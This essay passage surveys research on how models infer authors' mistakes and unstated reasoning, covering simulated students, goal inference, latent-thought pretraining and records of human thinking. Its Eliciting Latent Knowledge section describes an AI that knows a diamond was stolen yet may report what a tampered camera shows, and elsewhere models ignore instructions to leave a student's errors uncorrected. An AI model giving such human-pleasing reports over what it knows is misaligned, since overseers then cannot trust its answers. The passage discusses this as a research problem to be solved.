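Researchers have therefore mostly studied students. Schools keep students' wrong answers, thousands of students answer the same questions, and teachers know many of the misconceptions behind particular wrong answers. Students' goals are also clear, since nearly everyone who sits a maths test is trying to get the answers right.

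### One subtraction error

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who calculates 182 − 125 as 63 instead of 57 because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column (5 − 2 = 3 and 8 − 2 = 6).

*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978), described errors like this as faulty procedures. Brown and Burton broke subtraction down into smaller skills, such as borrowing, and replaced a correct skill with a faulty version. The resulting procedure predicts a pupil's answer to every problem, including the ones she gets right. The table compares the rule above with another common faulty rule, copying the bottom digit whenever the top digit is 0.

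| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Copy the digit under a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 − 125 | 57 | 63 | 57 |
| 140 − 25 | 115 | 125 | 125 |
| 187 − 125 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

A pupil who answers 125 to the middle problem could be following either rule. Both rules give the right answer to the last problem, so her work on it shows no sign of a misconception. A teacher can set 182 − 125 next to find out which rule she is using, but the reader of a memo has only what the author wrote.

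### From a wrong answer to a misconception and back

Few datasets link wrong answers to general misconceptions, so Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, looked for a way to train models without examples from students. Their method, MISTAKE, relies on a round trip. If a misconception explains a wrong answer, then a student who has the misconception should give that answer. One of their questions asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. The method has five steps:

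1. A language model sees the question and the correct answer, and writes three wrong answers, such as 2, 12 and 17.
2. A model infers a misconception from each wrong answer. For 17, it might be that the range is the largest number in the list.
3. Another model plays a student with that misconception and answers the question.
4. If the simulated student also answers 17, the example gets extra weight in training. If the student gives the correct answer, the researchers discard the example.
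5. The researchers train the models from steps 2 and 3 on the examples, use the trained models to produce new examples, and repeat this for four rounds.

Ross and Andreas tested the method on 1,857 school maths questions from Eedi, a learning platform. Teachers had written the incorrect answer options and described the misconceptions behind many of them. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and for the much larger GPT-4.1.

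| Task | Llama alone | Llama with MISTAKE | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the wrong answer that a given misconception leads to | 40.8% | 44.4% | 66.3% |
| Infer the misconception from a wrong answer (score from 0 to 1) | 0.178 | 0.204 | 0.271 |
| Write wrong answers that match the teachers' | 22.6% | 37.1% | 44.7% |

The paper reports these gains as 9%, 15% and 64.6%, but those figures are relative to Llama's starting scores, and the first gain is only 3.6 percentage points. Picking one of the three wrong options at random would give a score of 33%, so 44.4% is not far above guessing. Even GPT-4.1, which solved 92.4% of the problems, often failed to choose the answer that fitted the misconception.

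To score the second task, the researchers ranked the known misconceptions by their similarity to the model's description. The model earned 1/p if the teachers' misconception was in position p, and nothing if it was outside the top 25. The improvement on the third task came from keeping only answers that passed the round-trip check. The same check raised GPT-4.1's score from 44.7% to 49.0% without any training.

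The round trip shows that a misconception would produce an answer, but not that any student has it. In the example, 17 is also the second-to-last number in the list, so "The range is the second-to-last number" would pass the check, although probably nobody believes it. The better match with teachers' wrong answers is some evidence that the check favours realistic errors. But the teachers' labels are judgements about what a typical student would be thinking, so even a perfect score would not show that a model knows what a particular student thought.

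### Several explanations for one answer

In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for different lines of reasoning that lead to the same wrong answer. In one of their problems, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3 to sample her stew, and she has 12 when she sets the table. The package held 10 spoons, but the recorded student answer is 4. The student may have subtracted both 5 and 3 from 12.

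The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write twelve explanations for each wrong answer, in the voice of a confident seventh-grader. A second model continued each explanation from just before the final answer, to check that the reasoning led to the recorded wrong answer. A third judged how realistic each explanation was. Some explanations failed because Claude solved the problem and then changed its result to match the wrong answer. In Julia's case, it correctly reached 10 and then subtracted 6 without justification.

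Of 26,584 explanations, 67.3% got the top mark for realism, but 42.9% led back to the recorded answer. The researchers kept explanations that passed both checks and merged those with the same underlying misconception. This left 1,848 questions with at least one explanation, and 52.6% of those questions had two or more. A tutor that accepts the first explanation that fits may therefore correct a misconception that the student doesn't have.

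The study can't show how often this would happen, because it used GPT-3.5 to generate the tutoring examples and models to judge which explanations were realistic and distinct. The checking model probably rejected some good explanations, since it reached the recorded answer only 70.2% of the time in a test on the dataset's own examples of student reasoning.

### Holding on to a mistake

Ikram and colleagues trained this checker, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, because stronger models kept correcting the student's mistakes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a student's faulty working and told it to continue without fixing anything. The model reached the student's answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4%.

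Simulated students give up their mistakes just as easily in conversation. Do and colleagues told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, without telling them the misconception behind it. A simulated teacher then gave one of three kinds of feedback: advice that addressed the misconception, advice about a different misconception, or just a statement that the answer was wrong. The researchers measured how often the student switched to the correct answer, and combined the three rates into a score:

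selectivity = F(relevant) − ½ × [F(irrelevant) + F(generic)].

A student who changes her answer only after relevant advice scores 1, and one who changes it equally often whatever the teacher says scores 0. The table shows the results for four of the models on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Relevant advice | Advice about a different misconception | "That's wrong" | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
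| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models seem to treat any criticism as a cue to solve the problem correctly. Asking them to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. When the researchers first asked for the student's reasoning, the stronger models often wrote a coherent account that matched the misconception, then dropped it after the feedback. Further training on suitable replies helped much more, raising Qwen3 4B's selectivity by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on the Eedi questions.

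Do and colleagues assume that a real student would change her answer only if the feedback addressed her misconception. They didn't test this with students, and some people who hear "that's wrong" go back and find the mistake themselves. A model with a perfect score might therefore be simulating a student who is more stubborn than most real ones.

Newer models can do much better when the prompt states the misconception, as Yeltekin (2026) found in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* The study covers 30 misconceptions about the programming language Python. In one example, a program checks that a list is not empty and that its first item is 1. Python skips the second check if the first fails, but a beginner may think Python always runs both and expect an error when the list is empty. Thirteen models had to answer as a student with a given misconception would. In a separate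 task, they had to describe the misconception behind a wrong answer.

| Model | Gives the student's wrong answer | Gives the correct answer anyway | Describes the misconception correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 3.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.7% | 11.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-coder 30B | 45.0% | 53.3% | 68.3% |

Yeltekin suggests that coding models revert to the correct answer because their training contains so much correct code. Qwen3-coder's written reasoning sometimes started from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem. The pattern was reversed among the smallest models, where the 7-billion-parameter coding model followed the misconception in 53.4% of cases, compared with 38.3% for the ordinary version. Claude Fable 5 wrote the questions to expose one misconception at a time, and no students answered them. Real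 mistakes are usually harder to diagnose than the ones these questions were written to expose.

Studies comparing models' errors with real students' errors seem to conflict. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had five models write faulty solutions to 37 exercises and compared them with about 74,000 faulty student programs. Two annotators also judged 401 programs without knowing which ones students had written. The researchers concluded that the models' errors were functionally indistinguishable from students'.

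Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, found much weaker results when models had to predict a student's next message in real conversations with a tutor. When the student made an error, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini predicted it in only about 1–3% of cases, depending on the prompt. Smaller models trained on such conversations did so in 5–8%.

The two studies set different tasks. A generated Java error can look real if it resembles a mistake that any of hundreds of students made. Scarlatos and colleagues' models had to predict when and how one student would go wrong, and knowing which errors are common helps much less with that. The reader of the clinic memo has an easier task than predicting the manager's next error, because the manager has already made the error in question.

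### People who don't plan far enough ahead

Outside the classroom, a reader often has to work out a person's goal and mistakes at the same time. Many mistakes have a cause, such as not thinking far enough ahead, but standard inverse planning treats them as random noise.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this cause into the model. Their agent searches for a plan but stops after considering a limited number of situations. The limit varies at random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. The agent then follows the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. An observer reasons backwards through this process:

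P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal),

with the sum running over possible plans. There are too many plans to check them all, so the program keeps a sample of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It extends them as new actions arrive and gives more weight to those that predicted the actions.

Suppose a player in a maze uses its only key on a door that leads towards a red gem, but a second locked door stands behind the first. A yellow gem lies in the open. A player who wants the red gem and always plans the whole route would make this move only by accident, say 2% of the time. A player who wants the yellow gem might make it 5% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely before the move, the probability that the player wants the red gem falls from 0.5 to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.29.

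Now suppose that half of all players look only one door ahead, and that those of them who want the red gem open the door 90% of the time. For a player who wants the red gem, the probability of the move is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46. The probability that red is the goal rises to 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.05) = 0.90, so the mistake is now evidence for the true goal instead of against it.

In a pilot study with eight people, judgements about goals by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgements, compared with 0.51 for a standard method. They also tested the program on moves by five real players. After three-quarters of the moves, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in a gem puzzle with three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task with five possible goals.

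Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to two other kinds of mistake. The agent can temporarily pursue a garbled version of its goal, as when someone trying to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacks "paer". It can also do something it didn't intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. People who watched the blocks recognised "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. In the gem puzzle, a model that allowed for both short-sighted plans and slips matched people's judgements best overall (correlation 0.87), although simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were slips.

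These distinctions also help with text. If the manager had written that 1,000 appointments at £40 each cost £400,000, a reader would assume it was a slip. Forgetting to subtract the refilled slots looks more like a failure to think the calculation through. But a memo doesn't come with a list of possible goals.

### Mistake or preference?

All these models assume that people try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can never justify this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Two descriptions fit the clinic memo equally well:

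- The manager wants fewer missed appointments and chooses what best serves her aims.
- The manager wants more missed appointments and chooses what least serves her aims.

The second description reverses both her aims and her way of choosing, and the reversals cancel out. Both descriptions therefore always predict the same behaviour, including what she says when asked about her aims, so observing her for longer can't show which is correct. An assistant that adopted the second description would try to make more patients stay away.

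One response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Reversing the aims and the planner adds very little to the program, so the second description is about as simple as the first. An even simpler description is that the manager wants nothing and happens to behave this way. It needs only a record of her behaviour, while a realistic description also has to separate her aims from her biases. Part of this argument is informal, because someone could design a programming language in which any chosen description is short.

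The inference becomes possible again with a modest assumption about people. Suppose that 99% of people choose what serves their aims and 1% choose what defeats them, and that the two possible aims are equally likely beforehand. Then the probability that the manager wants fewer missed appointments is

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

This figure comes directly from the assumption, and a thousand more memos like this one would leave it at 0.99. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can work. They note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, which suggests that people already share some of these assumptions. They also mention research on learning how people plan, both by assuming they are close to rational and by training on examples. Maths tests are a convenient source of examples because the student's aim is clear.

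A general assumption about people is less helpful when both explanations are common, as honest errors and exaggeration are. The manager may have overlooked the refilled slots, or she may have left them in to win her director's approval. To tell which, a reader would need evidence about this manager, such as an email in which reception staff told her about the walk-ins.

### When other authors' errors cancel out

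A reader who only wants to know the true cost can ignore her motives and consult other authors. Suppose three authors answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216.

If three authors are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. If all three rely on the same source, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong 30% of the time.

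In most cases, authors share some mistakes and make others independently. Suppose that everyone shares a misconception on 20% of questions, and that on the rest each author errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each author is then wrong 30% of the time overall. The majority of three is wrong 23.4% of the time, and adding more authors cannot bring this below 20%. If each author is instead independently wrong 70% of the time, the majority of three is wrong even more often, 78.4% of the time.

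A language model can combine authors' answers in a similar way. If 30% of authors give the same wrong answer to a question, a model that predicts them perfectly gives that answer a probability of 0.3. If the model picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it is wrong as often as the authors are. If it always picks the most probable answer, it is right whenever most authors are.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained networks to predict moves in games between players below a certain rating. A network trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at a rating of about 1,500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly outplay them, which the researchers put down to less variety in the games. The experiment showed that a model can outperform the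 people it imitates. Developers now also train models directly on whether their answers are correct, which can also lead them to outperform the people who wrote their training data.

For the clinic memo, the benefit depends on the kind of error. Managers who make arithmetic mistakes get different wrong totals, which other memos would outweigh. But if most managers count refilled slots as losses, a model that learns from their memos will become more confident in that mistake.

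### Reproducing, correcting or reporting an error

Combining what different authors wrote helps a model find the true figure but hides what each author believes. To represent this manager's mistake, a model needs both her figure and a more accurate one. It can then reproduce the error, correct it or report it.

Reproducing the error makes sense when the model is playing a student for a trainee teacher, or predicting what the manager will tell her director. A model can silently correct a spelling mistake, but silently correcting the £40,000 is riskier, because the manager may have to defend a number she has never seen, and the model may be wrong about the clinic. Reporting the error avoids both problems. The manager can answer "Did you subtract the slots that went to walk-in patients?" in a few seconds, and the question does little harm if she has already subtracted them.

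Training can push a model towards the wrong choice. Pretraining rewards a model for repeating the author's error, since the rest of the memo will probably keep using £40,000. Later training on correct answers rewards it for fixing errors, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 kept correcting the students' working despite instructions not to. Neither necessarily teaches a model to mention the error.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, examined a related problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. Its developers want to train it to answer questions according to what it knows, but they can train it only on questions whose answers they are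 sure of.

The AI could do equally well in that training by saying what it has worked out about the vault or by predicting what a person watching the camera would say. The report calls the first kind of system a *direct translator* and the second a *human simulator*. Their answers differ only when the person would be mistaken, and the developers have no such examples because they chose questions they could answer correctly.

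The manager's figure raises the same problem. A model asked what missed appointments cost could answer £40,000 because a manager would say so, or give a lower figure because it has learned that clinics refill empty slots. Understanding people's mistakes well doesn't determine which answer the model will give, since a human simulator needs that understanding too. Checking the answer against an appointment book can reveal which kind it is, because the book shows the true cost in a case where the manager is wrong. Christiano and colleagues were most concerned about questions that people would get wrong and for which no such record exists. They did not find a training method that they could show would work for all of these questions.

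## Training models on the thought behind a text

Training a model on the clinic memo exposes it to the manager's proposal and figures, but not to the thinking that led to them. Ruan and colleagues tried to supply such missing thinking by having a language model write a *latent thought*, a reconstruction of the reasoning behind a passage, for each passage in a collection of web pages. They then trained a second model on the passages and thoughts together.

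The researchers wanted models to learn more from a limited amount of text, because the computing power available for training is growing much faster than the supply of human writing. They compare the method to how people read a research paper, checking its claims against what they already know and trying to work out how the author reached them.

### Writing the missing thoughts

Ruan and colleagues write X for a text and Z for the thought behind it, and describe writing as

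p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z).

An author has a thought with probability p(Z), then writes a particular text with probability p(X | Z). The researchers train one network to do two jobs. It learns to produce a thought followed by a text, which is p(Z, X), and it learns to infer a thought from a text, which they call q(Z | X). The training has four steps:

1. A program cuts each page into chunks of about eight sentences.
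2. The small model GPT-4o-mini reads a chunk and the three chunks before it. It writes out the background knowledge and reasoning that the chunk leaves unstated.
3. A random coin flip decides the order. If the thought goes before the chunk, the network learns to think and then write. If it goes after the chunk, the network learns to infer the thought. A marker tells the network which job it is doing.
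4. The network trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.

One of the pages explains principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer variables. It says it is necessary to begin by subtracting the average from the data. GPT-4o-mini's thought adds as a reason that the variances would otherwise reflect the average instead of the spread of the data.

The researchers tested the method on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. They trained every version on about 8 billion tokens in total, so training repeated the same material several times for most of them. The table shows scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

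| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of pages without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts paired with their passages | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The rise from 5.7% to 25.4% overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline used its 8 billion tokens poorly, repeating the same pages about sixteen times. But training with thoughts also beat training on many more fresh pages. Some of that advantage must come from GPT-4o-mini, which is far better at maths than TinyLlama and passes on some of its skill through the text it writes. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning, so they give a fairer comparison.

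If the thoughts helped by explaining particular passages, separating them from those passages should lower scores a lot. On MATH, scores fall by only 3 percentage points, so most of the gain there comes from extra mathematical reasoning that could have been attached to any page. On GSM8K, scores fall by 13 points, and pairing the thoughts with their own passages accounts for nearly all of the advantage over the paraphrases.

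### What the training objective measures

To find out how well the model predicts a text, the researchers would have to add up its probability under every thought that could lie behind it. There are far too many possible thoughts for this, so they use a lower bound instead:

log p(X) ≥ E[log p(Z, X) − log q(Z | X)],

where E is the average over thoughts that the model infers from the text. On the left, log p(X) is how well the model predicts the text when it allows for all possible thoughts. On the right, log p(Z, X) is high when a thought is a likely one to have and the text follows naturally from it. The last term, log q(Z | X), is high for thoughts that the model infers readily. Subtracting it means that the model does badly if it always settles on one thought when several could explain the text.

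The two types of clinic manager from the first section are equally common. Those who think patients forget use the phrase "text-message reminder" with probability 0.6, and those who think patients choose to stay away use it with probability 0.2. The phrase therefore has an overall probability of 0.4, and its log probability is −1.32 bits. The table shows the right-hand side for three ways of inferring the manager's belief from the phrase.

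| Inferred belief | Value of the bound |
|---|---|
| "Forget" 75% of the time, "choose" 25% | −1.32 bits |
| Each half the time | −1.53 bits |
| Always "forget" | −1.74 bits |

The first row reaches the true value because 75% is the right probability by Bayes' rule. Always answering "forget" gives the worst result of the three, even though it is the best single guess.

Here "right" means right according to the model's own p(Z) and p(X | Z). If these are wrong about how managers think, the model can still make the two sides equal by inferring thoughts consistently with them.

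### Thoughts that a model writes for itself

A model that learns only from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts is limited by how good those thoughts are. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried a loop in which the model writes thoughts for its own training. It samples several thoughts for each passage and gives each one the weight

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).

It then picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and the next version of the model trains on the chosen thoughts.

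Suppose that after reading the manager's phrase, the model infers "forget" half the time and "choose" the other half. The weights are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for "forget" and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "choose", so a "forget" sample is three times as likely to be selected as a "choose" sample. With four samples, the selected thought is "forget" about 69% of the time, and with more samples the figure approaches the correct 75%. The next version of the model trains on the selected thoughts, so its initial guesses are closer to 75%.

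The researchers first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts generated by GPT-4o-mini. TinyLlama then generated its own thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens, with four samples per passage, and the researchers retrained it from its original state in each round. Its MATH score rose for three rounds, or for four when they fine-tuned each version on similar problems before testing it. It beat models trained on text without thoughts, including one that used the same amount of computing. Taking more samples per passage also helped, up to eight, the most they tried.

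When the model saw only a few worked examples before the test, its GSM8K scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of a model trained on plain pages. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at understanding ordinary language. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning.

### Stretching web pages with thoughts

Mathematical pages suit this method because a capable model can fill in the missing steps in a proof or calculation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tried the same prompt on 164,000 general web pages. They cut each page at evenly spaced points, had Llama 3.1 8B write a thought for each cut, and inserted the thoughts into the page. With 32 thoughts per page, averaging 424 tokens each, the added text is about eleven times as long as a typical page of 1,243 tokens.

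The researchers trained a small model, with 300 million parameters, on these *megadocs* and the original pages, then measured how well it predicted new web pages without added thoughts. They express the improvement as data efficiency, which is how many times as much real text a model would need to predict equally well without synthetic text.

| Added to the real pages, 32 per page | Data efficiency |
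|---|---|
| Rephrased versions, shuffled | 1.48 |
| Rephrased versions of the same page, joined end to end | 1.64 |
| Latent thoughts inserted into the page | 1.80 |

Joining the rephrased versions into one long document, without any reconstructed reasoning, achieves half of the improvement over shuffling them. One reason both kinds of long document (megadocs) help is that they let the researchers train for about five times as many steps before the model began to overfit. With the training settings that suited shuffled rephrasings, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of generated texts.

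Llama 3.1 8B is also much larger than the model it was helping, so the thoughts may have passed on knowledge from its own training. But Kim and colleagues found that a student model five times as large gained more from the same synthetic text. That would be surprising if the gains came only from a much stronger teacher. They say that Ruan and colleagues saw no such improvement in predicting mathematical pages, so a model can get better at solving problems by training on latent thoughts without getting better at predicting what people write.

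### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

In both studies, the model that writes a thought can already see the passage it has to explain. A model can instead think before it sees what comes next and earn a reward if the thought improves its prediction.

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, did this with ordinary web text. An earlier method from 2022, STaR, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the correct answer to a question. Quiet-STaR uses the next few tokens of the text in place of an answer:

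1. The model writes several short thoughts after every token.
2. It combines its prediction after each thought with its prediction without one. A small added network decides how much weight the thought gets.
3. A thought earns a reward if it makes the real next tokens more likely than the average thought at that point does.

The researchers applied this to Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. Without any training on the test tasks, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common-sense questions. The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict. Writing thoughts makes a model slower to use. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes how to train it to return gradually to ordinary prediction, with no written thoughts.

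Later methods differ mainly in what earns the reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons and then names the next token, and it gets a reward only if the token is exactly right. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, give partial credit:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p(next token | text).

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't write thoughts. This training raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. The gap narrowed after both versions had the same post-training, with scores of 42.5% and 39.9%. Generating thoughts takes a lot of computing, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that their method also beat ordinary training that used 35 times as much text and a similar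 amount of computing.

Matching exact tokens is an odd way to judge whether a model has inferred the thought behind a text. A manager who thinks patients forget might write "forgetful", "busy" or "absent-minded", and a reader who has understood her shouldn't lose credit for expecting a different word from the one she chose. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a model instead writes a thought and a whole continuation, and a larger model judges whether the continuation matches the original closely enough in content. Before this stage, the first model learns to imitate thoughts that the larger model has inserted into web text.

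The table gives average scores for Llama-3-8B on five maths and science tests, before and after a final stage of training on maths problems.

| Earlier training | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Plain web text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Web text with inserted thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Inserted thoughts, then rewards | 33.9% | 38.4% |

Most of the lasting improvement comes from imitating the inserted thoughts, because the final stage removes much of the advantage gained from the rewards. Stronger models seem to benefit less. The scores that Tan and colleagues list for Qwen3-8B average 59.0% without any of this training and 59.5% with it, although the averages reported in the paper don't match the listed scores. Imitation alone reduced the average to 42.9%.

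### Why the rewards favour calculation

Nearly all these tests cover maths, science or common sense, so they show little about whether the thoughts help a model understand authors. There is also reason to expect the thoughts to help less with understanding authors, since, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, they could not improve a model that already predicted text perfectly.

Writing down the clinic manager's most likely belief can make a model's prediction worse, because the model stops accounting for the other belief she might hold. After the phrase "text-message reminder", a model that has weighed both possible beliefs correctly gives a sentence about busy or absent-minded patients a probability of 0.4. Suppose it writes down the thought "She believes that patients forget" and raises that probability to 0.5. If the sentence appears, the thought improves the prediction by log₂(0.5/0.4)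 = 0.32 bits. If it doesn't, the thought worsens the prediction by log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits. The sentence appears only 40% of the time, so the thought worsens the prediction by an average of 0.03 bits.

A thought can therefore earn a reward on average only where the model predicts imperfectly without it. For example, a model that can't multiply two large numbers in one step may manage it in several. Real models also weigh people's beliefs imperfectly, so a thought about the author could still help them, but it would earn no more reward than any other thought that improved the prediction equally.

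### Thoughts that fit but never happened

Suppose the manager first considered charging patients for missed visits, but learned that the law forbids it and then remembered the text messages her dentist sends. A model asked for the thought behind her memo is more likely to write that forgetting is a common cause of missed appointments and that messages are cheap. Either line of thought leads to the memo. The bound favors thoughts that are plausible and predict the text, whether or not the author actually had them.

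Better inference wouldn't recover the abandoned idea. If 1 in 100 managers who propose reminders first considered a charge, and those who did write the same memo as the rest, then a reader of the memo should put the chance that its author considered a charge at 1 in 100. A model that samples and reweights thoughts perfectly would reach the same figure, because it generates those thoughts from the memo and they add no information about her.

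A model that reconstructs an author's thinking may leave out her dead ends altogether. Ruan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to use "concise, simple, and declarative language" and to give the reasoning behind each claim in the passage. An idea that the author rejected usually supports none of her claims. They then trained TinyLlama on these tidy examples of human thinking, and in later rounds on thoughts it had generated itself.

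The thoughts a model infers are also likely to show more understanding than the author had. Whoever wrote the page on principal component analysis may have copied the instruction to subtract the average without knowing why. For the clinic memo, a model can explain the £40,000 by multiplying 1,000 by £40, which matches the memo's total without mentioning the refilled slots that the manager overlooked. The consistency check in MISTAKE, the method for explaining students' wrong answers, has the same weakness because it accepts any misconception that produces the student's answer.

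Methods that hide the continuation from the model avoid one form of this problem, because the model can't justify a sentence it hasn't seen. But they still reward any thought that helps predict the continuation, whether or not the author had it. Ruan and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as a proxy for human ones, but did not compare them with any record of what an author was thinking. Whether the thoughts match the author's hardly matters if the aim is to make a model better at maths, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the model to find out what an author was thinking, because the model may have learned to attribute orderly and correct reasoning to everyone.

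### Recording people as they think

A model could learn what real thinking is like from people's records of their own thoughts. These records could replace the thoughts GPT-4o-mini generates at the start of the training loop. Ruan and colleagues say they did little to explore other sources for these first thoughts.

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. It offered to pay for transcripts of text adventure games in which the narrator's thoughts accompany each passage of the story. It would pay $200,000 for the first ten transcripts, each about 1,000 steps long, and another $1 million to anyone who could produce them on a larger scale. The institute wanted to train a language model to write such thoughts before its own text, hoping this would make the model easier to understand.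 A few months later, other researchers showed that large models would write out their reasoning if the prompt contained a few examples, which made a special dataset seem less necessary. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a model on the project's transcripts. They would be an imperfect record of thought, because people who write down their thoughts for a reader can tidy them.

Psychologists try to prevent tidying by asking people to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind without explaining it. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best reviewed 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud hardly affects how well people do a task, whereas asking them to explain their thoughts does. In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues studied how people search for solutions by recording 640 people thinking aloud as they tried to make 24 out of four numbers, then using software to transcribe and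 code the recordings. The recordings include combinations that people tried and gave up on, the dead ends missing from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. Writers may find thinking aloud harder than puzzle-solvers do, because they have to speak one set of words while composing another.

Keystroke logs record every key press and its timing without interrupting the writer, and they include sentences that the writer later deletes. The KLiCKe corpus contains logs from about 5,000 adults writing short argumentative essays. In a 2023 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, entrants trained models on logs from the same project to predict the essays' grades. The organisers had replaced every letter and digit with "q", so the logs showed when a writer deleted a sentence but not its wording.

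ScholaWrite, a dataset from 2025, records nearly 62,000 changes made to five computer science papers over four months of writing. Each change is labelled with a purpose, such as planning or improving clarity. Its creators trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the dataset to predict what a writer would do next and to revise text. The labels give only the general purpose of each change, so a model can learn from them when people usually reorganise a section, but not why a particular writer did.

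Drafts and revision histories are much more plentiful. In 2022 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model called PEER on Wikipedia's edit history, treating the comments that editors leave with their changes as plans for those changes. Many of these comments are only brief notes such as "fixed date". The clinic memo's revision history would show that the manager dropped the idea of charging for missed visits if an earlier draft proposed it, but not if she rejected it before she began typing.

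### Cost and consent

Apart from public edit histories, these records are small. If the KLiCKe essays average 400 words, the corpus has about 2 million words of finished text. The first stage of the training loop used 240 million tokens, or roughly 180 million words. If people write 1,000 words an hour while thinking aloud and earn £15 an hour, recording the thoughts behind that much text would take 180,000 hours (about a year for 100 full-time writers) and cost £2.7 million in wages. A large AI company could easily pay that, but most university researchers could not. The loop is meant to extend a small set of real thoughts to more text, so a much smaller set might be enough, though that would need testing. The records could also provide the ground truth for tests of author inference.

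Consent is harder to get for thoughts than for finished text. People delete sentences they don't want anyone to read, but a log keeps them. The rhythm of someone's typing can help to identify them even if their name is removed. A clinic manager who thinks aloud may also mention patients and colleagues who haven't consented. Companies that run online word processors hold far more drafts than any research project, but people who accept that a service stores their old drafts may not expect it to train a model on them.

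Asking for permission also affects what people reveal. A manager who knows a researcher is recording her might say that patients forget their appointments, but would be less likely to mention that she hopes the proposal will impress her director.

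## How to test whether a model infers what authors omit

Testing a model takes far fewer recorded thoughts than training one. A hundred clinic managers could supply enough for a useful test in two hours each. The illustrative protocol here combines methods from published studies, and its results are invented.

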